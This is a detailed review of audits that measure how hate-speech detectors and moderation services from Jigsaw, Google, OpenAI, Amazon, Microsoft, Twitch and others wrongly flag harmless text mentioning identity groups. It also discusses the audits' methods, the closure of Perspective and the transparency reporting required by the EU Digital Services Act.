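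The first experiment measured error rates on four labelled datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, and HateXplain contains short posts. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focus on implicit hate, which conveys contempt or stereotypes without slurs. In each cell below, the first figure is the false positive rate and the second is the share of hateful texts that the service missed.

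| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% |

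Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, but it also missed three quarters of the hateful ones. On Civil Comments, Google missed almost no toxic comments but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

False positive rates depended at least as much on the dataset as on the service. Amazon wrongly flagged 7% of harmless texts in ToxiGen and 44% in HateXplain, where every service wrongly flagged at least 41%. An audit that used only one of these datasets could have made the same service look cautious or reckless, depending on the dataset. Civil Comments probably makes Perspective and Amazon look better than they are. Jigsaw published the dataset and also runs Perspective, and *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier report from the same project, suggests that Amazon had trained its model on the data.

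The published ToxiGen figures for OpenAI's service can't be right. Half of the texts were hateful, so error rates of 5.6% and 33.2% would mean an accuracy of about 81%, but the reported accuracy is 70.3%. The 2024 report gives error rates of 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't match that accuracy either. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% reproduce both the reported accuracy and the reported F1, so the likely cause is a misplaced decimal point. If so, OpenAI's service had fewer false positives than the table shows but missed over half of the hateful texts.

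Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, the most extreme result for a single group. Of the 400 statements, 200 were harmless. Even if the service caught every hateful statement, it flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones, or 92.5%.

For the other group comparisons, Hartmann and colleagues mostly relied on pinned AUC, which doesn't distinguish flagging too much from flagging too little. The results varied between datasets. On Civil Comments, OpenAI's service scored lowest on comments about LGBTQIA+ people (72%), but on HateXplain it scored highest on them (95%). Some of the samples were also small. Only 130 of the Civil Comments texts were about Latino people, half of them harmless, so one wrong flag would raise that group's false positive rate by 1.5 percentage points.

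### How the auditors turned scores into verdicts

Each service returns scores for several categories. Hartmann and colleagues picked the categories that best fitted each dataset and used the highest score among them. This is a reasonable way to avoid missing hate that a service puts in another category, but it penalises services with many categories. Suppose every category has a 3% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. A service with six categories, like Perspective, would wrongly flag 17% of harmless texts, and one with 16, like Google's, would flag 39%. Real categories overlap, so the effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

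The services' categories also cover different content. Microsoft's four categories were offensive language, profanity and two kinds of sexual content, and none was for hate. Its error rates therefore measure how a filter for offensive language performs when a customer uses it to find hate speech, as customers may well do.

An audit's results also depend on the fixed threshold it uses. With a lower threshold, Perspective would have caught more of the hate in ToxiGen but also produced more false positives. Google leaves the choice of threshold to its customers and tells them not to rely on the scores.

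The datasets were roughly half hateful. This makes the flags look more reliable than they would be on a real website, though it doesn't change the false positive rate. With Amazon's error rates on Civil Comments, about 8% of flags are wrong if half of the comments are toxic. If only 8% are toxic, as in the full dataset, nearly half of the flags are wrong. The overall rates on Civil Comments and ToxiGen also come only from texts on which all annotators agreed, so the services probably make more errors on ordinary comments.

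### What changed when the identity term changed

In their second experiment, a swap test, Hartmann and colleagues paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones, such as "gay" with "straight" and "Muslim" with "Christian". They subtracted the score of the marginalised version from the score of the dominant one, so a negative result means the marginalised term scored higher. They tested 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs made from HateXplain posts.

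LGBTQIA+ terms scored higher on average than their counterparts in every service and in both kinds of text. The mean gap for "gay" was −0.24, which could raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.3 to 0.54, above a threshold of 0.5. The mean gap for the broader LGBTQ+ label was only −0.05, so an audit that reported only that label would have missed most of the gap for "gay".

Amazon's service had the largest gaps, which were for Muslim and Jewish terms, but these disappeared in hateful text. Gaps for women and Black people were small, and terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than the corresponding terms for white people. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall.

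A small gap between two terms can mean that both score low or that both score high. For example, "Being Black is fun" scored 0.31 on average across the services and "Being White is fun" scored 0.33, but both scored well above "Being Female is fun", at 0.16. The small gap for Black people is therefore weak evidence that the services treat harmless text about them well.

The real posts also contained little harmless text about some groups. Of the 4,140 pairs with Muslim terms, 97% came from hateful posts, which leaves about 120 from harmless posts. The templates had no sentences about disability, and the real posts supplied only 31 pairs, too few to draw any conclusion.

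### Which words and which kinds of text

In the third experiment, Hartmann and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the words in texts that the services had misclassified. This took more than a million queries and, for Perspective and Microsoft's service, two weeks of continuous requests.

Identity terms were among the words that contributed most to false positives. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, the top five were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". "Gay" was also in the top five for Google, Microsoft and Perspective on HateXplain. The analysis covered only errors, so it can't show whether these words have less influence when a service classifies a text correctly.

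Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives, a 5% sample, and sorted them by type. They used the Shapley values to help decide why the service had flagged each one, so their categories aren't independent evidence about the role of identity terms. The table gives the main types as percentages of each service's false positives.

| Type of text | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
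|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16 | 12 | 35 | 9 | 16 |
| Slur used without hate | 16 | 13 | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| Objection to hate | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Hateful after all | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Coder unsure | 10 | 13 | 17 | 9 | 11 |

The figures of 18% and 15% are shares of each service's errors, not error rates. Google's service made far more errors than OpenAI's, so neutral mentions of a group were a much bigger problem at Google than these figures suggest.

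The coders judged 13% of Perspective's apparent false positives and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful, and they were unsure about a roughly similar share. This suggests that the published false positive rates for these two services are somewhat too high. The coders' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.61 even without the texts that one of them was unsure about.

### Why Google's error rates and swap results disagree

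Google's service had very high false positive rates on text about some religious groups, but the swap test found no large gap for Muslim terms. Hartmann and colleagues found this hard to explain and suggested that the false positives may come from other words, such as "Islam". But the swap test included "Islam" among its 34 terms, paired with "Christianity".

A simpler explanation is that Google's service detects religion as a topic. Its categories include "Religion & Belief", so an auditor who takes the highest score across all categories will count a high score there as a hate-speech flag. The scores below are invented.

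| Sentence | Religion score | Insult score | Highest score | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My neighbour is Jewish" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Yes |
| "My neighbour is Christian" | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.90 | Yes |
| "My neighbour is tall" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | No |

The first sentence is wrongly flagged, so it raises the false positive rate for Jewish people. A swap test compares it with the second sentence and finds no gap, because both get the same score for the same reason. The third sentence would reveal the cause, but a test that only swaps one religion for another doesn't include it.

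The attribution results fit this explanation. Google's top words for false positives on ToxiGen were "weapon", "mormon", "drunk", "hindu" and "bullying", and those on HateXplain included "tax" and "christians". Google's service also has categories for weapons, illicit drugs and finance.

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) supports this as well. The researchers also took the highest score across Google's categories. They compared harmless text about each group with all harmless text in the same dataset, dividing the group's median score by the overall median for Google and Perspective, and the group's false positive rate by the overall rate for services that return flags. A value of 1 means that the group does no worse than the dataset as a whole. The table gives some of their results on Dixon and colleagues'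 template sentences.

| Harmless templates about | Google, scores | Perspective, scores | OpenAI, flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 2.16 | 0.37 | 0.0 |
| Other religions | 2.16 | 0.57 | 0.1 |
| Disabled people | 1.65 | 2.92 | 0.0 |
| LGBT people | 1.16 | 3.60 | 3.59 |
| Straight people | 0.93 | 2.28 | 1.83 |
| White people | 0.59 | 1.29 | 0.0 |
| Non-white people | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.0 |

Google's scores were equally high for Christians and for other religions, so replacing a mention of one with the other would show no difference. In film and television text, Proebsting and colleagues traced Google's high scores for disability to its "Health" category and those for non-Christian religions to "Religion & Belief". In a regression on harmless text from all their datasets, mentioning Christianity raised Google's score by 0.31, compared with 0.02 for other religions.

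In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues called Google's over-flagging "puzzling". They wrote that they couldn't rule out an error of their own, but that the over-flagging persisted when they changed the selection of categories. They don't list the selections they tried. If the rates stayed high without the religion category, the topic explanation would be wrong or incomplete. An auditor who has kept the category scores can check this without new queries by recalculating the false positive rate from the toxicity, insult and derogatory language categories alone.

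Google's false positive rates apply to customers who block text with a high score in any category, but they are weak evidence of the rates for customers who use only the categories closest to hate.

### Comments, film plots and television episodes

Proebsting and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether filters on AI writing tools would block harmless stories about some groups. They tested Google's and OpenAI's moderation services, Perspective, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. The test data included about 544,000 comments, posts and template sentences, and about 24,000 longer texts, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes.

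The researchers counted a summary as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, or had the equivalent television rating, so nobody had to label the summaries by hand. This method is fairly safe for measuring false positives because a summary is usually tamer than the film. They used crowd-sourced lists to decide which group each film was about. For instance, a film counted as about women if it had two named women who talk to each other about something other than a man.

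The table gives the group with the worst ratio for each service.

| Service | Comments, posts and templates | Film, television and other longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Non-Christian religions, 1.20 | Non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| Perspective | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| OpenAI, flags | Non-Christian religions, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
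| Claude | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

OpenAI's ratio of 5.05 for men is the largest, but its overall false positive rate on the longer texts was only about 3%, so it wrongly flagged roughly 15% of the longer texts about men. Claude had a lower ratio but wrongly flagged about 25% of them. The ratio also doesn't show whether a service flags too much overall, because a service that flagged every text would have a ratio of exactly 1 for every group.

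Two of the figures reported for Claude cannot both be correct. The false positive rate on the shorter texts is 60%, and a ratio of 1.97 would put the rate for text about white people at 118%.

The results for men probably have little to do with words for men. The film lists for men included films about kings, princes and brothers, which may contain more fighting than average. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged longer texts per service, and violence was the most common theme for every service except Llama Guard. They acknowledge that differences between the plots may explain part of the gaps. A wrongly blocked story about two brothers is still a false positive, but changing "brothers" to "sisters" might not have prevented it.

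They also read 50 of the shorter texts that OpenAI's service had flagged. Of these, 42 were political and 23 expressed bias against a group. Those 23 count as false positives only because the dataset labelled them harmless. Many readers would agree with OpenAI that they are harmful, so OpenAI's ratio for non-Christian religions may partly reflect labelling errors in text about Muslims and Jews.

OpenAI's service had near-perfect results on most of the templates, but Proebsting and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained it on sentences of this kind. The training apparently worked for templates about religion, race and disability but not for those about sexual orientation, and it didn't prevent the higher rate on real text about religion.

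### The audit that ranked Google fairest

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, compared Google's moderation service with Perspective and the services from OpenAI and Clarifai. They used Civil Comments texts that mention a single group, as well as 1,147 political comments from Reddit. They found Google's service the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair, the opposite of what Hartmann and colleagues had found.

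The disagreement comes from how bias was measured. Achara and Chhabra calculated demographic parity, which compares the share of comments flagged for each group, whether or not the flags were correct. They counted a comment as flagged by Google if any of the service's 16 category scores reached 0.5. By that rule, Google's service flagged a much larger share of comments about every group than the other services did, which left little room for a difference between groups. Their benchmark for fairness was a program that flags comments at random, which has no gap between groups but wrongly flags half of all harmless comments.

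Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 improved Perspective's results and worsened Google's. One would expect this if Google's small gap at 0.5 came from flagging too much text of every kind.

OpenAI's demographic parity gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. Some of this may be correct behaviour. In Civil Comments, raters labelled 28.4% of comments about gay people and 22.8% of those about heterosexual people toxic, so a detector that always agreed with the raters would have a gap of 5.6 points. The excess over 5.6 points could come from wrong flags on comments about one group or missed toxicity in comments about the other, and demographic parity does not distinguish between the two.

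The study also tested whether rewording a comment changes the verdict. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the comments, OpenAI's service changed its verdict on at least 32% of those about sexual orientation and 20% of those about gender. Most changes were from flagged to unflagged. Many may have been justified, because the paraphrases often softened insults, but when the researchers checked paraphrases of 200 harmful comments by hand, they judged only 19 harmless.

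### Language models and OpenAI's current service

Fasching and Lelkes included OpenAI's newer service, omni-moderation, in their test of seven systems on 1.3 million generated sentences. They mostly published average scores for hateful sentences, which vary by system and by target group. For hateful sentences about Christians, the average score was 0.97 from Mistral's moderation service, 0.81 from OpenAI's and 0.59 from both GPT-4o and Perspective. For the same sentences about "woke people", Mistral's average was 0.94 and OpenAI's was 0.42.

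Perspective's score estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, whereas the language models rated hatefulness on a numerical scale, so 0.59 may not mean the same thing in both, and neither score is a rate of flagging. Some of the differences between groups may be deliberate. A service that defines hate as an attack on a protected group should score attacks on Christians higher than attacks on people with a political outlook. All 958,500 hateful sentences use the same 55 basic phrases, so the test is less varied than its size suggests.

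*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to measuring false positives in the current service. It repeats an earlier test of detectors on text that language models had written about 34 groups. On about 7,800 texts with human labels, omni-moderation caught 85% of the hateful ones and Perspective caught 87%. The published precision figures imply that omni-moderation wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless texts and Perspective about 23%.

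Text about gay people stood out, and all but one of the nine detectors did badly on it. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so 85% of its flags were wrong. One of these harmless texts said that gay people are awesome and that its writer was glad to be gay. The counts don't give a false positive rate, which also requires the number of harmless texts Perspective didn't flag. They must also include texts the study didn't generate, since it generated only 486 about each group.

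Becker and colleagues blame their thresholds, which they had chosen to maximise F1, because the problem didn't appear in the original study's results. But the thresholds can only be part of the explanation, because each detector used the same threshold for all 34 groups. A badly chosen threshold would explain a high false positive rate in general, but not why the errors were concentrated in text about gay people. Harmless text about gay people must also have scored higher than harmless text about other groups.

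The researchers used GPT-5-mini to label the newly generated texts. Omni-moderation scored best on every measure against those labels, which the researchers attribute to both models coming from OpenAI. When they compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels, they found that it had labeled about 18% of harmless texts as hateful. Its labels were least accurate for text about Asian and Black people and most accurate for text about Christians. If omni-moderation makes the same mistakes, some of its false positives will be counted as correct, and more of them for some groups than for others.

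### Agreement between the audits, and services since replaced

The audits most consistently found problems with content about gay people and sexual orientation. LGBTQIA+ terms scored higher on average than their counterparts in all five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested, and sexual orientation had the largest gaps in all four that Achara and Chhabra tested. OpenAI's template results were clean except on sexual orientation. An earlier study of drag queens' tweets by Dias Oliva and colleagues found, according to Hartmann and colleagues, that Perspective over-moderated LGBTQ communities and people objecting to hate. That study is weaker evidence about identity terms because it examines what members of a group write, which may include friendly insults.

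The agreement among these audits is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because several share test material. The Hartmann, Proebsting, and Achara and Chhabra audits all used Civil Comments, and the first two also used the same templates. A peculiarity of either source would affect more than one audit. The generated texts in the 2026 study are the main check from outside this shared material, and they gave results in the same direction.

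The audit results for Black people seem to conflict. Hartmann and colleagues report that the services flag too much harmless text about Black people, but that swapping identity terms changes scores only slightly. Results from Proebsting and colleagues help explain this. Perspective gave harmless templates about white people higher scores than those about non-white people, and Llama Guard and Claude had their worst ratios on the shorter texts for white people. If "white" also raises scores, swapping "black" and "white" will understate the effect of both words.

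Several of these results are for services that have since been changed or replaced. The two Hartmann audits and the Achara and Chhabra audit tested OpenAI's text-moderation models, which OpenAI has deprecated in favour of omni-moderation. Microsoft now documents a severity scale instead of the four categories tested in 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 have successors. The old results don't show whether the newer versions are better or worse on identity terms.

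Perspective appears in five of the six audits, more often than any other service except OpenAI's, whose underlying model changed over the same period. Later auditors could therefore use Perspective as a rough common reference point, although Jigsaw may have updated it without saying so. After Perspective closes, auditors will have to compare new services with its published scores on old texts.

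## Whether the tested endpoint is the system people meet

The commercial audits measured what a service returns when someone sends it a text, but people who post on a website are also affected by how its operator uses the detector. The operator chooses a threshold and may also run other filters, have staff check flagged posts, or let users appeal. Each of these steps changes how many harmless posts the website removes, and some can change which groups lose the most of them.

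### From a flag to a removal

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about group A and 3% of those about group B, and a website receives 10,000 harmless comments about each. The table shows how many of these comments the website would delete under four hypothetical policies.

| What the website does with flagged comments | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them automatically | 1,000 | 300 |
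| Deletes them automatically and restores some on appeal | 840 | 252 |
| Holds them for staff, who wrongly delete 10% of the harmless ones | 100 | 30 |
| Holds them for staff, who wrongly delete 20% of the harmless ones about A and 10% of those about B | 200 | 30 |

An audit of the endpoint would report false positive rates of 10% for group A and 3% for group B in all four cases. The second row assumes that 20% of the affected commenters appeal and that 80% of those appeals succeed. Human review in the third row prevents nine in ten wrongful deletions but leaves the ratio between the groups unchanged. In the last row, the staff are more suspicious of comments about group A, and the ratio doubles from 3.3 to 6.7. Even if the staff never made a mistake, 1,000 harmless comments about A would wait for approval, compared with 300 about B.

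Other filters add their own errors. If the detector wrongly removed 10% of harmless comments about group A and a word list blocked another 4%, the website would automatically delete 14% of them. An audit of the detector alone would miss more than a quarter of those deletions.

Platforms often publish figures on appeals, but these are a poor substitute for error rates. Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level but the number that succeeded more than doubled, so Meta had probably removed more harmless content than before. Nobody outside Meta can work out how much more, because many people never appeal. Davy also notes that willingness to appeal varies between groups, so errors would seem rare for a group whose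 members had given up on appeals.

### A detector as a filter for training data

Some uses of a detector involve no review or appeal. AI developers have used detectors to filter the training data for language models, and nobody tells the author of a web page that a filter removed it. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues studied this practice with Perspective in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained language models on a large collection of web pages after removing every page that scored above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter left 22% of the pages. These thresholds are far below the ones that websites and researchers usually choose, so a false positive rate measured at 0.7 would be no guide to the errors of such a filter.

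The researchers then had the models continue given passages and scored the results with Perspective. For the model trained on unfiltered data, "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the outputs that Perspective flagged, compared with 0.7% of all outputs. Perspective was about six times as likely to flag an output containing the word as an average output. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, "gay" appeared in 30.2% of flagged outputs. Filtering had made real abuse rarer in the outputs, so Perspective's mistakes probably made up more of what it flagged. The higher percentage doesn't mean that Perspective had become worse.

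One of the researchers read 50 of the texts as a rough check and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. With so few texts, the 95% interval for the false positives runs from 21% to 46%, and the unclear texts could be either false positives or toxic. The 32% is also a share of flagged texts, not a false positive rate.

The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering made predictions worse for text about women than for text about men. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. These models are old and small, but the experiment shows how a detector's errors can affect people who never learn that anyone used one.

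### Testing AutoMod on Twitch itself

Few platforms let outsiders test moderation without exposing other users to hate. Shukla and colleagues searched the 43 largest platforms for one with a closed space for experiments and adjustable machine-learning tools. They chose Twitch, a live-streaming site whose AutoMod tool scans chat messages. Streamers can set AutoMod to one of five levels for each of several kinds of content. AutoMod puts flagged messages in a queue for the streamer or a moderator to allow or reject.

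The researchers opened channels that only they could watch and ran three automated accounts in them. One account sent the messages and another read the chat as a viewer would. The third received Twitch's notices about held messages, which named the category and the words responsible. Between December 2024 and January 2025 they sent about 300,000 messages, including more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. This would take about eight days of continuous sending at 0.43 messages per second, the rate they managed within Twitch's limits. Twitch kept banning the accounts, so the researchers had to create 30.

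The table gives the results for the strictest setting.

| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

Twitch's AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages. On DynaHate, which people wrote to fool detectors, it blocked hateful and harmless messages equally often, which is no better than chance. Swearing may explain many of these false positives, since nearly 73% of them contained profanity. The researchers also gave Twitch's guidelines to seven open language models, which caught between 72% and 86% of the hate in a sample of 10,000 texts, compared with 24% for AutoMod. Good detectors were available, but their results don't show what Twitch's users met in the chat.

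In a separate test of harmless text, the researchers picked 20 sensitive words and phrases that are not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in educational or empowering sentences. One was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way." Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. The strictest setting caught barely more implicit hate than the middle one, 6.42% compared with 6.31%.

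The 89.5% is not AutoMod's false positive rate for identity terms, because the researchers chose the phrases for their sensitivity, and some of them, such as "ISIS", don't name a group protected by Twitch's rules. They also asked for ten sentences per phrase, and if the phrase itself triggers AutoMod, ten sentences are little more informative than one. AutoMod blocked only 2% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, which are also about minority groups. That figure is probably too low for ordinary chat, because the researchers kept only statements that another detector had scored as clearly harmless. The true rate for mentions of a group is presumably between 2% and 89.5%, and the audit can't narrow it down much.

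"Blocked" also means held for a moderator's decision. Nobody reviewed the queue in the test channels, so the audit measured flags rather than final removals. On a real channel, a moderator might release the message about LGBTQ people, but in a fast live chat a message released ten minutes late is of little use.

Some messages, mostly ones with particular slurs, reached neither the viewer account nor the queue, which a test of AutoMod alone would have missed. Shukla and colleagues infer that Twitch runs another, undocumented filter before AutoMod. When they switched off AutoMod's category for race and religion, this filter's share of the hate that Twitch still caught varied by target group, from 37.4% for Black people to 8.6% for Muslims and 6.1% for Jewish people.

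AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when the researchers sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in harmless ones. Testing isolated messages therefore seems fair, at least in this respect. But the researchers did not test Smart Detection, an optional feature that learns from each channel's moderators. They also compared groups only by how much hate AutoMod caught, so the audit has no false positive rates by group. Anyone with suitable harmless texts could use the same method to measure them.

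### Two interfaces from one provider

A company's own products may also moderate differently from the service it offers to developers. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive questions and statements to Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT in October 2025, once through the developer interface and once through the public website. An automated judge classified 18% of each model's website answers as affected by moderation, compared with 9% of Gemini's and 13% of ChatGPT's answers through the developer interface.

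This evidence is only suggestive for hate-speech detectors. The study looked at a chatbot's replies, the gap for ChatGPT amounts to five answers, and the judge agreed with human annotators in fewer than half of the comparisons of how much the two interfaces moderated. Still, it is a reason to test the product itself where possible instead of assuming that the developer interface behaves the same way.

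### How Perspective changed, and what its closure ends

Even an endpoint that a platform uses may not stay the same for long. According to the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw retrained Perspective without offering version numbers that researchers could select or publishing a list of changes. It announced updates in an online group, but warned that the announcements might not cover all of them. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, since slurs and coded language change. But a researcher whose results differed from one year to another couldn't easily tell whether the comments or the model had changed.

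Updating a detector could change its scores substantially. The review cites a 2023 study in which Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known set of text prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. Audits of false positives would have the same problem. If the measured false positive rate for comments about Muslims fell by half between two audits, the company might have fixed a bias, or it might have lowered all scores and started missing more hate.

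Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and this limit was undocumented. An identity term after that point would have had no effect on the score, and an auditor who didn't know about the limit could have mistaken the lack of effect for fairness.

Researchers have both tested Perspective and used it as a measuring tool. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 83 evaluated the service, and the other 140 used it to study online discussions, filter training data or grade language models. When researchers train a new detector on Perspective's scores and then check it against Perspective, the check can't reveal mistakes that both detectors make. Raters who share a detector's bias create the same problem.

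Jigsaw gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing Perspective at the end of 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another service. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun a past audit of Perspective. The silent updates had already made exact reruns doubtful, but researchers could at least repeat the queries and see what had changed.

To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Auditors can use these to calculate false positive rates at new thresholds or with better labels, but not to test new sentences, swap identity terms in old ones or find out how an earlier version would have scored the same text. The release contains only record numbers and scores, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. The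 review recommends that Jigsaw publish the model versions and the instructions given to raters, which would make the biases easier to explain.

### Fixed versions, unpublished tests and inspection

A provider can solve some of these problems by giving every model version a permanent name, keeping old versions available for a stated time and publishing what changed. Hartmann and colleagues want this for any tool that a research field depends on, and note that a widely used program for testing language models already numbers its tests this way. They criticise OpenAI's moderation service because customers reach it through a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change. Open models such as Llama Guard solve part of the problem because anyone can keep a copy, but an auditor who does so should also record the prompt.

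A platform can keep updating its detector while offering fixed versions. Running the same test on the old and new versions while both are available would show whether a change in results came from the model or from the texts. If the provider offers no fixed versions, an auditor can send the same few hundred texts at the start and end of the audit. Different scores would show that something had changed, but not what.

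Unpublished test sets help keep the test sentences out of a detector's training data. But outsiders can't check labels they can't see, and the provider still receives every sentence as soon as the auditor sends it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the procedure beforehand, write new sentences for each audit, and release them with their labels afterwards.

Neither remedy shows that the endpoint behaves like the platform. A provider could also treat an auditor's queries differently from ordinary ones. The most direct solution is a right to inspect records of real decisions. An inspector could draw a random sample of posts, including ones the platform left up, and see each post's score, the threshold, any other filter involved, the reviewer's decision and the result of any appeal. After labelling the posts, the inspector could calculate false positive rates at every stage. Sending the same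 posts to the public endpoint would show whether its results match the platform's.

### What the Digital Services Act gives auditors

Since February 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required all but the smallest online services to report on their moderation at least once a year. The reports must include what the European Commission calls the "accuracy and rate of error" of automated systems. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

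The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires companies to report accuracy, precision and recall (the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught). It lists the false positive rate only among further examples that a company may discuss. Where possible, companies should also describe how errors vary across groups, "such as demographic categories". The regulation doesn't specify whether those groups are the people who wrote the posts or the people mentioned in them.

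Large platforms' first reports in the common format covered the second half of 2025. Their reports for the first half of 2026 were due by the end of August, and smaller services must publish their first full-year reports in this format by the end of February 2027. The European Commission says the format makes it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Comparing their error rates is much harder. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports from eight platforms. The table gives some of the overall figures the companies reported.

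| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.520 |
| Snapchat | 0.840 | 0.940 | 0.950 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.002 |

YouTube's automated systems apparently caught 0.15% of the content that broke the rules, yet were right 98.9% of the time. When most content is harmless, they could be right that often by leaving nearly everything alone.

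In principle, anyone can calculate the false positive rate from accuracy, precision and recall, as long as all three come from the same set of posts. For TikTok, the calculation implies that roughly 95% or more of the tested posts broke the rules, and that the systems wrongly flagged at least 40% of the harmless ones. The test posts were probably mostly ones that TikTok had already removed, or the three figures come from different samples, so the 40% should not be read as TikTok's error rate on ordinary posts. Snapchat's figures can't describe a single set of posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 0.89, which is higher than the accuracy it reports. They may be averages over several systems.

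The breakdown by language was also incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke the figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn. Separate rates for German and Polish would help an auditor compare the languages, but they would not show whether a system flags harmless German posts about Muslims more often than those about Christians.

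The EU also runs a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision and the reason for it. The eight platforms submitted about 630 million records for the second half of 2025. The records don't contain the posts or let researchers link a decision to its post, so nobody can use them to check whether a removal was correct. They also don't reliably show whether a machine made the decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database records as fully automated.

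Article 37 of the law requires independent audits of the largest platforms. Zornetta (2026) considers this one of the law's most significant innovations, because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms disclose about themselves. An auditor working inside a company could in theory do the inspection described above, but the published audits have not gone that far. According to Davy, the audit reports and the platforms' own risk reports rarely include measures that would let outsiders judge whether moderation works.

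Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data that platforms don't publish. Davy reports that this route is now open but expects it will be some time before anyone knows what researchers can learn from it. It looks like the most promising route for auditing false positives on identity terms, provided that researchers get the posts a platform left up as well as those it removed, enough harmless posts about each group, and a record of what each filter and reviewer decided.

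None of these provisions requires a platform to publish false positive rates broken down by the group a post mentions. Anyone who wants those rates still has to measure them, either by querying a detector from outside or by obtaining posts and the decisions made on them, then labelling the posts independently.
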